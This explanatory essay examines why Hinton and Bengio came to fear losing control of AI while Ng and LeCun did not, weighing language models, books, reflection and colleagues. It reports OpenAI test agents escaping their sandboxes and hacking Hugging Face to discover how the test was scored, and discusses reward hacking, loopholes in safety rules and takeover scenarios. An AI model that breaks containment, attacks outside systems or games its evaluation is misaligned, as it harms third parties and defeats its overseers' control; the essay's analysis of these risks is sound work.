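He said he signed because systems like ChatGPT could disrupt democracies in the short term. His other reason was that advances people were already working on could lead to a loss of control within some years, with consequences that might be much worse.

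Bengio wrote in the essay that language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about people and society, which somebody could exploit. He realised that a person with limited skills could turn a harmless system into a malicious one at almost no cost by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model a little more on a small set of new examples. Others were already turning chatbots into agents. Auto-GPT, a program that appeared that spring, took a user's goal, had the language model break it into subgoals, and let the model act on the internet to achieve them.

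In 2019 LeCun had objected that nobody had a good design for an autonomous system. Auto-GPT was not a good design either, and it was no threat to anybody, but it showed how little work it took to give goals to a system that had none. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Remnick that existing systems were very unlikely to break free of human control. Bengio agreed, but he worried about someone giving goals to a system smarter than people in the way Auto-GPT had done with an existing one.

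Signing this letter meant more than signing the 2015 letter, because this one called on companies to stop doing something profitable. But a six-month pause was a modest remedy, only a tenth of the shortest period in Bengio's forecast, and he soon concluded that the problem of control might take much longer than six months to solve.

### "One plus one equals two"

Bengio began to read more about AI safety that spring and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, a point the essay calls "critically important". In the Obsolete interview, he connected this to his new timeline, saying that people don't know how to make safe AI and that AI may arrive in five years.

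He told Obsolete that part of the difficulty comes from training. Language models first learn to imitate what people write, and since people sometimes pursue their goals in harmful ways, a good imitator may do the same. He was more worried about the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for responses that people approve of.

Suppose a person reads each answer and presses a key to approve it, and training makes the model pursue those key presses. The model can get them by writing good answers, but a sufficiently capable model could also get them by taking control of the keyboard. Researchers call this reward hacking. Russell's coffee robot interferes with people for a similar reason.

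In 2023 the evidence for this was mostly theoretical or came from much simpler systems, and Bengio didn't claim that chatbots were about to take control of anyone's keyboard. He said they could already deceive people to achieve a goal, but probably not very well. He did claim that "we don't have the inkling of a way" to build such systems that is convincingly safe, whereas in 2019 he had thought it reasonable to expect that people would find one.

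Researchers don't yet know how to make superintelligent AI safe, but if human-level AI takes 20 years, they may well find out first, as LeCun expects. Bengio grants that there may be solutions, but he worried that the time might be short and that governments, which would have to enforce the solution, are slow.

Bengio then said that even if somebody found a safe method, other people could decline to use it, because they had malicious aims or wanted machines with interests of their own. Lovely, his interviewer, mentioned that Google's co-founder Larry Page had reportedly called it speciesist to oppose superintelligence. Bengio said the computer scientist Richard Sutton had made the same argument, and that the argument gave him "the creeps". Bengio wanted governments to make it a crime to work towards machines that could overpower people and were designed to be self-interested, as they do with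 human cloning.

Bostrom's argument depends on a machine whose goals go wrong by accident. Bengio thinks somebody might choose the wrong goals on purpose, which makes the step about misalignment optional.

### Putting the argument into numbers

The FAQ turns all this into a formula. Bengio asks readers to assign probabilities to four statements, all of which assume that governments don't introduce relevant new rules:

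- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

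The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio did not assign values to the probabilities, so the ones used here are invented. If A has a probability of 50 percent, B 20 percent, C 30 percent and D 60 percent, the bracket comes to 0.44 and the whole risk to 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.4, or about 9 percent. Someone who trusts the defences more and puts D at 95 percent, but keeps the other figures, gets a risk of about 1 percent.

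The formula treats deliberate misuse and accidental misalignment as independent, which they probably aren't, since both become more likely if anyone can get hold of such a system. It also doesn't supply values for the four probabilities, but it helps show where people disagree. Ng mostly disputed A, at least before 2020, whereas LeCun's guardian machines are a reason to raise D.

Bengio thought outcomes short of extinction were also worth avoiding. He told Obsolete that he preferred the term "loss of control" to "existential risk", and compared losing control of AI to losing control of an animal, where the damage depends on how powerful the animal is. He hoped extinction was unlikely, but said he did not know what would happen if machines could overpower people.

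### "Lost"

The change upset him, though newspapers may have misreported his feelings. On 31 May 2023, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* quoted him as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, repeated the first sentence in a Fortune headline the same day.

Bengio opens his essay by denying that he told the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost over his life's work, calling it "a statement I never made". By his account, he said that the situation is emotionally challenging for people who have built their careers and identities around the idea of bringing something useful to humanity.

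The two accounts conflict, and archived copies of the article can't settle which is right, because they show only what the BBC printed. The quotation was in the first version, and the BBC kept it through several revisions. Perhaps Bengio objects mainly to the headline, since the quoted sentence doesn't say what he felt lost about, but his denial seems broader than that. It is safer to describe his feelings in the words he chose himself.

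Bengio writes that he was changing his mind about "something very personal", whether his work fitted his values. He had spent his career trying to bring machines closer to human intelligence, and for most of it he hadn't considered that the results might do harm. Now he wondered whether he had contributed to "something that could be greatly destructive". He calls this painful, and writes that people brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments because they want to see themselves as good.

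He also thought about his 20-month-old grandson. On Bengio's new estimate, human-level AI would arrive when the boy was between about 6 and 21. The old estimate of about 50 years also fell within the boy's likely lifetime, but like Hinton's 2070 it had not felt urgent. Bengio writes that on some days he wished he could go back to the time before 2023, before these thoughts preoccupied him.

Bengio says this psychology partly explains why AI researchers disagree so strongly. His account of his own past is believable because he admits to something unflattering, but the psychology doesn't help to decide who is right. A sceptic could say that love for a grandchild makes a person see dangers that aren't there, just as pride in a career makes them overlook real ones. Bengio concedes that biases probably still affect his thinking, and he urges people on both sides to examine theirs.

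Bengio justifies acting despite this uncertainty with an example from the history of physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent and thought it conservative to play the possibility down. Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and to take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should be as careful as Fermi about what they claim in their papers, but anyone making decisions should take precautions, as Szilard did. This is a good reason not to wait for certainty, though it doesn't establish how much to give up for a given level of risk.

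### From warnings to institutions

In May 2023, Bengio and Hinton were the lead signatories of a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories signed it too. By August, Bengio had testified before the US Senate.

In November 2023 he got the job of leading a report on the scientific evidence about the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. Obsolete compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Bengio had said in the interview that such a body was needed, pointing out that the IPCC summarises existing research for governments and does none of its own. The project became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025.

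A summary was the least demanding of Bengio's proposals. He also called for a group of countries to agree on safety standards and put up trade barriers against AI products from countries that didn't. He wanted publicly funded research modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also wanted democracies to develop AI systems that could defend them against hostile AI if these measures failed.

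In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build advanced AI that is safe by design. The project follows from his comments to Obsolete two years earlier, when he attributed some of the danger to training methods and hoped that researchers could find other ones. His design, which he calls Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Canada and Germany jointly awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars (216 million US dollars), according to *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*, an AFP interview published by The Times of Israel in September 2026.

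Bengio can use the money to test whether anyone can build intelligence without autonomy, which Bostrom had doubted. If he succeeds, he will have solved only the technical half of the problem as he describes it, because other developers could still prefer to build agents.

His warnings have become more specific. In Davos in January 2026, he told Sharma that people must plan for the possibility of human-level AI within a decade, and that developers had no "equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake" (Sharma 2026, *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon*).

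After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he told AFP that such autonomous action was the central threat. He called the destruction of humanity an extreme case and said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He said that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time". In 2018 he had still called such scenarios science fiction, and he had been expecting them for about three and a half years. That September he was a co-author, with Hinton, of the paper on automated AI research.

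CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* on 24 November 2026. Bengio had also written in his essay three years earlier that researchers were racing to build systems they could not control, "myself included until now".

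## Who else changed their view, and why did Ng and LeCun keep theirs?

Few other prominent researchers have clearly changed their view. Bart Selman and Douglas Hofstadter come closest, but neither fits the description as well as Hinton or Bengio. Ng and LeCun saw the same language models and remained unworried. LeCun thinks such models will never reach human-level intelligence, and both expect engineers to control AI by finding and fixing its faults.

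### Ng asks for an explanation

Ng and LeCun quickly opposed the six-month pause that Bengio had called for. They explained why in an online conversation in April 2023, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

Ng seemed more open two months later. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed. Ng (2023) addressed it the following week in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers. He wrote that he respected both men but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, so he asked readers whom he should talk to and promised to report back.

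In the letter, Ng also argued against worrying. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had written that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and a website that collects old panics, such as the fear that elevators cause brain fever. But such a collection leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those in the 1920s about lead in petrol. Ng himself saw one difference this time, that prominent scientists shared the fear.

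Ng talked to Hinton that month. According to Analytics India Magazine, both thought AI researchers needed to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had done on climate change. They also agreed that language models understand the world, the question Hinton had called the crux of his disagreement with LeCun, but Ng still wasn't alarmed. Ng apparently also spoke to Bengio in June, but that conversation is less well documented.

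By December Ng had made up his mind. In his newsletter he described giving GPT-4 a mock command for starting a nuclear war, then telling it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointing out that people are the biggest cause of them. As in Bostrom's paperclip story, killing everyone would achieve a goal that sounds harmless. However Ng phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the command and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

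The result is evidence against the crudest version of the story, in which a machine takes an instruction literally because it doesn't know what people mean. But Bostrom and Russell worry about machines that could overpower people, which GPT-4 could not do. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse violent requests. A test in a chat window is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act with real power.

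In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, Ng told a US Senate forum the same month that there were "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" about AI. He compared AI to electricity, which has too many uses to list easily. According to Constantin, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at roughly one in 10 million. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) stressed to the same forum how fast AI was improving, noting that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

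Ng's figure is a million times lower than Hinton's lower figure of 10 percent within thirty years. If there is an even chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century, Ng's figure implies at most a one in 5 million chance that it would wipe people out. Airlines have achieved roughly that level of safety, with one fatal accident in every several million flights, but only after decades of crashes. Ng could defend his figure by saying that superintelligence is almost impossible this century, but that would be his old argument that it is far off, made with far more certainty than he ever claimed. In June he had said only that he couldn't see how extinction would happen, which doesn't justify such a small number.

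### The motives behind the warnings

In October 2023, Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Hinton countered on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

Ng repeated the accusation in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Ng told Bloomberg TV that he was "quite dismayed" and that a "wave of PR has kicked up again", according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. But he granted that AI carries some risks, including in cybersecurity.

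In New Delhi in October, he listed three motives companies have for talking of doom, NDTV Profit reported. He said such talk gets them publicity, convinces investors that the technology must be powerful, and helps persuade governments to restrict free models, which threaten any company that has spent billions of dollars training its own.

Ng is probably right that some companies benefit from fear. But people can profit from true warnings too, as makers of smoke alarms do. His theory also explains the companies' warnings much better than those of Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, or Bengio, who never took a job with a technology giant. LeCun's version could be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. In October 2023 he wrote on X that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to companies that were lobbying against open research.

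LeCun and Ng disagree about whether fear is good for business. Ng calls it "great PR", but LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be right, since a claim that impresses investors may frighten everyone else. But if LeCun is right about the public, publicity is a poor explanation for why companies keep issuing the warnings. Constantin adds that when her outlet reported on September's resignation posts, it found people imitating one another but no sign of a coordinated campaign.

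LeCun also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. If so, that is a good reason to be careful not to exaggerate the danger, but it doesn't affect whether the danger exists.

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answered accusations about motives by saying that those who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in developing AI faster. Ng has founded several AI ventures, and LeCun runs a new one.

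From 2015 to 2018 Ng argued mainly that human-level AI was too distant to work on. By 2026 he was talking mostly about companies' motives and about engineering, as in his comparison with aircraft. The change makes sense, because he can no longer point to bad translations as a sign of how far the field has to go. But his new position is harder to test than a forecast, because he can call almost any accident short of a catastrophe an engineering problem that somebody will solve.

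### Why LeCun doesn't trust language models

LeCun doesn't think language models lead to human-level AI, so their progress alarms him less than it alarmed Hinton and Bengio. A Korean report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), covered his remarks in Seoul on 12 October. He said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that it is not clever enough to control humanity. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear.

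LeCun has supported his view of language models with two calculations. The first compares how much data a model and a child take in. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which a person would need some 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to more than 10¹⁵ bytes, at least fifty times as much as the model's training text. He concluded that a machine can't learn from text alone what a child knows about the world.

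Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns, because most of what a child sees at one moment is the same as what they saw a moment earlier. People who are blind from birth miss nearly all of this visual data and grow up just as intelligent.

The second calculation is about errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and that nothing later can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

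(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it hasn't held up well. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often correct earlier mistakes in them.

LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is also large, because AI research consists mostly of the two. Bengio argues that an AI could be dangerous without having every human ability. If it matched the best people at AI research, copies of it could develop the missing abilities.

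### The machine LeCun wants to build

LeCun wants to replace language models with world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and what effect an action will have. He founded AMI Labs to build them after twelve years at Meta, Facebook's parent company. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, he expects them gradually to displace language models at the centre of AI. He described the design in a paper in 2022. In simplified form, the machine would choose what to do like this:

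1. It estimates the current state of its surroundings.
2. It proposes several possible sequences of actions.
3. The world model predicts the result of each sequence.
4. A cost function scores each result. The cost is low if the result achieves the task and high if it breaks a built-in safety rule.
5. The machine carries out the sequence with the lowest cost.

LeCun thinks engineers can build in the safety rules so that the machine can't change them. This answer is more specific than the one he gave in 2019, when he didn't explain why a powerful machine would let people correct its objective.

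But such a machine would resemble the one in Russell's coffee example much more than a chatbot does, because it would search for the plan that best achieves a fixed objective. In 2019 LeCun objected that nobody had a good design for such a machine, and he is now trying to build one.

Bengio explains how safety rules could fail in a machine like this. People can't write down everything they would find unacceptable, so the rules are only approximate and have more than one interpretation. If the machine's goal is easy to achieve under every interpretation, nothing goes wrong. If the goal is hard, the machine will also find loopholes in the rules as it searches for a way to achieve it, just as a company's lawyers find ways to raise profits within the letter of the law. LeCun could answer that engineers will close the loopholes one by one, as legislators do. Bengio doubts that people would get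 many attempts against a machine smarter than the best legal team.

LeCun's timeline has become much shorter, too. In 2018 he thought human-level AI might take 50 or 100 years. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. That is well within Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when their estimates fell this far, but LeCun did not, because a long timeline had never been his only reason for dismissing the warnings.

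He mainly disagrees with them about control. According to Fortune (2023), in June 2023 he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In Seoul he went further, saying that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Bengio's 2019 reply to the jetliner comparison still applies, since engineers can learn from an accident only if people survive it.

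### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed meant mainly to find out how the test was scored.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity and that such incidents are "totally preventable".

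Ng also called the faults engineering problems and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously since then. He told his audience in New Delhi that nobody blames a hammer when a person dents a wall with it. He warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it", according to NDTV Profit.

He has a good point that OpenAI is responsible, since it chose to run the test, and that it shouldn't blame its software. But a company can be fully responsible for an accident and still be unable to prevent the next one. A hammer hits only what somebody swings it at, whereas OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

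LeCun's description of the agents is closer to Hinton's than it sounds, because both men describe machines that pursue an assigned goal with little regard for anything else. In September, Ma reported Hinton's view that the main concern of AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not people's well-being. According to METR, agents behaved roughly this way in July, when they broke into another company's computers to do well in a test, a small but real example of an instrumental goal.

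LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped this attack. It is much less certain that people could build a sandbox to hold a machine more capable than they are, and one escape from a badly built sandbox is little evidence either way. The incident does count against his 2019 claim that only "unbelievably stupid" people would leave out safeguards, because by his own account one of the leading AI companies had built terrible ones.

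### Bengio's other replies

Bengio and LeCun are friends who have argued about this in public many times. In June 2023 both took part in the Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat, and The Hub (2023) interviewed them beforehand. In his 2024 essay, Bengio answers objections he had heard in such debates.

He tells people who think human-level AI is decades away that laws, regulators and treaties can take years or decades to set up, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious may start too late. This applies Russell's asteroid argument to politics, and it holds even if the technical problem turns out to be easy to solve.

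Bengio is more divided in his reply about open models. Ng and LeCun both want anyone to be able to use and study AI, and LeCun is more worried about large companies capturing the regulators than about extinction, according to De Agostini. Bengio agrees that open models may currently do more good than harm, because they let universities research safety. He also worries about a few companies gaining immense power. But a company can't take back a model it has released, or repair faults found in it later.

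Some defenders of open models say that good people outnumber bad ones, so the good AIs would defeat the bad ones. LeCun suggested something similar in 2019 with his guardian machines. Bengio answers that the larger side doesn't always win, because some weapons favour the attacker. Someone could develop a virus in secret and release it everywhere at once, and the defenders would have to look for a cure while people were dying. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, but the example shows that outnumbering the attackers doesn't guarantee safety.

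He also answers people who compare the concern with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal loss outweighs everything else. Bengio says the chance isn't tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause harm on the level of extinction. That is 500,000 times Ng's figure, though Ng's covers only a century. The respondents were guessing, as Bengio more or less admits when he calls such answers intuition. Still, the survey makes it hard to claim that only a fringe of the field takes the danger seriously.

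His general reply is that with so much at stake, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much progress a government should give up for how much safety, so someone could accept everything in the essay and still oppose a pause.

### Who signed the 2023 statement

The statement that prompted Ng's letter said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". David Krueger, Bengio's former student, proposed the idea of a one-sentence statement. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

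Signing this statement is better evidence of concern about extinction than signing the 2015 open letter, because the statement is only about extinction. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer had changed their mind. Russell and Tegmark signed after giving the same warning for years. The statement also includes no date or probability, so people who thought the danger remote could sign it too.

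The signatories weren't a random sample of the field either. Ng's letter quotes Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, as saying that a large, quiet majority didn't share these fears. Aidan Gomez helped invent the transformer and then founded an AI company, in which Hinton had invested. Interviewed by O'Brien (2023) for *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, Gomez called the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the models could do.

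### Other possible reversals

Selman is the best other example among AI researchers. In January 2015 he said that an AI takeover was not a big worry, but in 2023 he signed the statement. That is a large change, but signing didn't commit him to the view that the danger is near, so he meets only part of the definition of a reversal.

Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long been sceptical of AI. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described asking the language model GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It answered with a date, and he concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he said in a podcast interview that he thought about AI every day and that "human beings are soon going to be eclipsed". He thought it conceivable that the machines would destroy humanity.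 He changed his view as suddenly as Hinton did, and he made both statements in public, but the first was about what neural networks understood, not whether they were dangerous.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, changed his view more slowly. In a 2008 blog post, "The Singularity Is Far", he doubted that machines would transform the world even by 2300. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety and signed the statement the next year. But in March 2023 he also wrote a post explaining why he was not terrified of AI, so he took the risk seriously without sharing Hinton's alarm.

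Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doesn't count among the researchers who dismissed the warnings and later changed their minds. In 2015 he gave a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, a much shorter timeline than most of his colleagues had, and said that such machines would not be under human control. He said much the same in 2023, when he told people to prepare for the succession from humanity to AI but not to fear it. Sutton accepts much of what Bostrom predicted but disagrees about whether it would be bad. Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook with him, signed the statement.

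Other deep learning researchers, including Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud and Jeff Clune, are worried about AI or work on making it safe, but none of them is known for dismissing the risk earlier. Clune's 2019 paper on algorithms that would themselves produce AI already discussed the dangers of succeeding. Max Welling and Nando de Freitas aren't known to have reversed their views either. De Freitas wrote in May 2022 that reaching human-level AI was now mainly a matter of scale, a confident forecast that didn't dismiss the risk.

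No deep learning researcher as eminent as these is known to have warned of extinction and later withdrawn the warning. Bengio softened his view a little in January 2026, when he told *Fortune* that his work at LawZero had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution, but he continued to warn people. Bostrom has also shifted somewhat. In November 2023 he told the website UnHerd that although the risk was real, public fear of AI might now go too far, and that it would be tragic if people never developed advanced AI.

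## Did books, language models or personal reflection cause the reversals?

Language models are the best-supported cause. Hinton and Bengio had both set the danger aside mainly because it seemed far off, and systems such as PaLM and GPT-4 led them to think it might be near. Books had less influence. Russell's *Human Compatible* probably made Bengio less sure that people could control superhuman machines, but this doubt hardly affected him until he thought such machines might arrive soon. Personal reflection came mostly after the two men changed their minds, and it influenced how they acted on their new beliefs.

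### Books

If books had caused the reversals, Hinton and Bengio should have changed their views between 2014 and 2019, when the three books came out.

Hinton's public position moved away from Bostrom's between 2015 and 2018, if it moved at all. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but in 2018 he told people to worry about nuclear war and viruses instead. When Hinton left Google, the economist Joshua Gans traced the long-run worry about AI back through Bostrom and Isaac Asimov to Mary Shelley. That history is fair, but it doesn't show where Hinton got the idea, because people can pick up such an old idea almost anywhere.

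Bengio's view shifted a little between 2018 and 2019. In 2018 he thought it was fine for some people to study the question. In 2019, after reading a preprint of Russell's book, he endorsed it and told LeCun on Facebook that it was not too early to start thinking about the problem. He made these statements at the time, so the evidence for the shift doesn't depend on his memory. The cause is less certain, because Russell was also arguing his case in the same Facebook thread.

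The shift was small, though. Bengio wrote in 2023 that the book had not changed his "fundamental belief" that AI research was on a good course. The book had a larger effect on Judea Pearl, an eminent computer scientist who called himself a convert after reading it.

### Language models

If language models were the cause, Hinton and Bengio should have changed their minds soon after encountering particular systems. The same systems should also have alarmed other people whose only objection was that the danger was distant, but not those who expected humans to keep control of AI.

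The timing of Bengio's reversal fits the explanation that language models caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The following March, just over a week after GPT-4 came out, Bengio signed a letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The dates fit Hinton more loosely. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, but the earliest sign of his alarm is the email he sent to Roger Grosse ten months later. In between, he published his paper on mortal computation, in which he was still looking for ways to run neural networks on hardware more like the brain. According to *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), PaLM's explanation of a joke "shocked" him, and he concluded that digital intelligence might be "a much better form of intelligence". To reach that conclusion, he also needed the comparison between digital and analog hardware, which came from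 his own research.

GPT-3 complicates this explanation. It was far ahead of earlier language models when OpenAI released it in 2020, but neither man issued a warning, probably because it didn't do what each of them thought would be hard. Both had told Martin Ford in 2018 that neural networks could not yet reason well, and Bengio had also doubted that they could learn what words mean from text alone. PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 then seemed to do some of these things. Ford had published these expectations years earlier, so neither man could have invented them afterwards.

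LeCun's case also fits. He has shortened his timeline from 50 or 100 years to perhaps a decade, but he remains calm because he expects engineers to keep control.

Seeing a capable language model was not enough to alarm every researcher who had talked mostly about timing. Ng had objected mainly that human-level AI was too distant to work on, so ChatGPT should have worried him, but it apparently didn't.

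### Personal reflection

If personal reflection changed what Hinton and Bengio believed, something personal should have happened before the change.

The obvious candidate for a personal cause of Bengio's reversal is his grandson, who gave him a reason to care about what might happen in 5 to 20 years, but not a reason to think that human-level AI would arrive by then. The boy was 20 months old in August 2023, so he was born around the end of 2021 and was almost a year old when ChatGPT came out. Yet Bengio describes the time before 2023 as free of worries about superintelligence.

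Reflection may even have delayed Bengio's change of mind, because accepting the argument meant questioning what he calls "the value of our work". His student David Krueger, who had no long career to defend, was worried a decade earlier. But Krueger may have worried earlier only because he expected human-level AI sooner, so the comparison is weak evidence that Bengio's career held him back.

Reflection explains Bengio's conduct better. Many researchers who decided that human-level AI was near have gone on building it, but Bengio asked whether his work fitted his values, and later founded an organisation to look for a safer way to build AI.

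There is even less sign that reflection changed Hinton's beliefs. His age helps to explain why he retired, but not why he thought machines would overtake people. He told Lazarus that he had no real regrets, because the risks had looked "a long way off" when he chose his career. This suggests that he thought the facts had changed, not that he had found fault with his earlier values.

### Persuasion by colleagues

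If worried colleagues persuaded Hinton and Bengio, the two men should have changed their minds after talking with those colleagues. Other people who had similar conversations should have tended to change their minds too.

Hinton says that talking to Grosse encouraged him to leave Google and speak out, which concerns his actions rather than his change of mind. He also told Lazarus that he regularly talked to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then the chief scientist of OpenAI, who was "quite concerned". Those conversations may have mattered, but Hinton did not say when Sutskever became concerned or which of them influenced the other. Bengio found Hinton's Cambridge talk persuasive, but heard its argument after he signed the letter.

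LeCun has argued with Bengio for years, and Ng discussed the risk with Hinton in June 2023, but neither LeCun nor Ng became alarmed. So talking with worried colleagues isn't enough on its own to change a researcher's mind, though it may affect someone who already has other reasons to worry.

They do seem to affect how worried Hinton is. In May 2023 he suggested to Lazarus that people who understand so little about two possible outcomes should give each a 50 percent chance. He has since said he settles on 10 to 20 percent because other people are more confident than he is. Paul Christiano's talk in 2026 then made him more alarmed again. He was already concerned before both changes.

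### Freedom to speak

Hinton may have been worried for years and able to say so only after leaving Google. He did become more outspoken. In March 2023, before news of his departure, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By early May he was telling Lazarus that there was "a significant chance" of it, and that anyone who works for an organisation inevitably censors himself.

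But this explains a delay of at most a few months, since he wrote to Grosse in February. Working at Google also hadn't stopped him from saying something at least as gloomy in 2015, when he told Bostrom in front of a reporter that he was in "the camp that is hopeless".

Leaving Google helps to explain how outspoken Hinton became, but not why his beliefs changed. Bengio changed his mind during the same months and had no technology company to leave. Ng left Baidu in 2017 and was still comparing superintelligence to overpopulation on Mars in 2018. LeCun continued to dismiss the danger after he left Meta.

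The table compares the five explanations. It includes Douglas Hofstadter, who partly fits the definition of a reversal. It leaves out Bart Selman because his signature on the 2023 statement doesn't show why he signed.

| Person | Books | Language models | Personal reflection | Colleagues | Leaving an employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No visible change in 2014–2019 | Strong evidence, together with his hardware research | Little sign of it before the change | Encouraged him to speak; later affected how worried he was | Made him more outspoken |
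| Bengio | Small change in 2019 | Strong evidence | Followed the change and affected his conduct | Hinton's talk strengthened a view he was already forming | Does not apply |
| Hofstadter | No evidence | Fits, since he had doubted what the models understood | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| LeCun | Rejected Bostrom's argument when Ford put it to him | Shorter timeline, no alarm | No evidence | Argued with Bengio and Russell, no alarm | Left Meta, no alarm |
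| Ng | No evidence that he read one | No alarm, though he had objected mainly on timing | Asked readers whom he should talk to, then kept his view | Talked to Hinton, no alarm | Left Baidu, no alarm |

### Why the same news alarmed some and not others

A simple calculation shows how the same language models could alarm Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun or Ng. The numbers are illustrative, and none of the four has endorsed them. Take a person's concern to be the product of two factors:

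concern = P(human-level AI arrives within 20 years) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives).

Suppose the second factor is 10 percent. Suppose also that a researcher thinks human-level AI is as likely to take more than 100 years as less, with the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. That yearly chance is about 0.7 percent. The chance of arrival within 20 years is then

1 − 0.5^(20/100) ≈ 12.9 percent,

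and the researcher's concern is about 1.3 percent.

Now suppose that language models persuade the researcher that such machines have a 90 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, much as Bengio came to think. The second factor is still 10 percent, so concern rises sevenfold, to 9 percent, although the researcher has learned nothing new about whether people can control the machines.

How much concern increases depends on the starting estimate. Bengio once said his old estimate was about 50 years. If that is the median, the chance of arrival within 20 years is 24 percent and concern starts at 2.4 percent, so concern rises less than fourfold.

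Someone who trusts engineers as much as LeCun does might put the second factor at one in 100,000. The same change of timeline then also raises concern sevenfold, but only from about 1.3 in a million to 9 in a million, which is still too small a risk for anyone to resign over.

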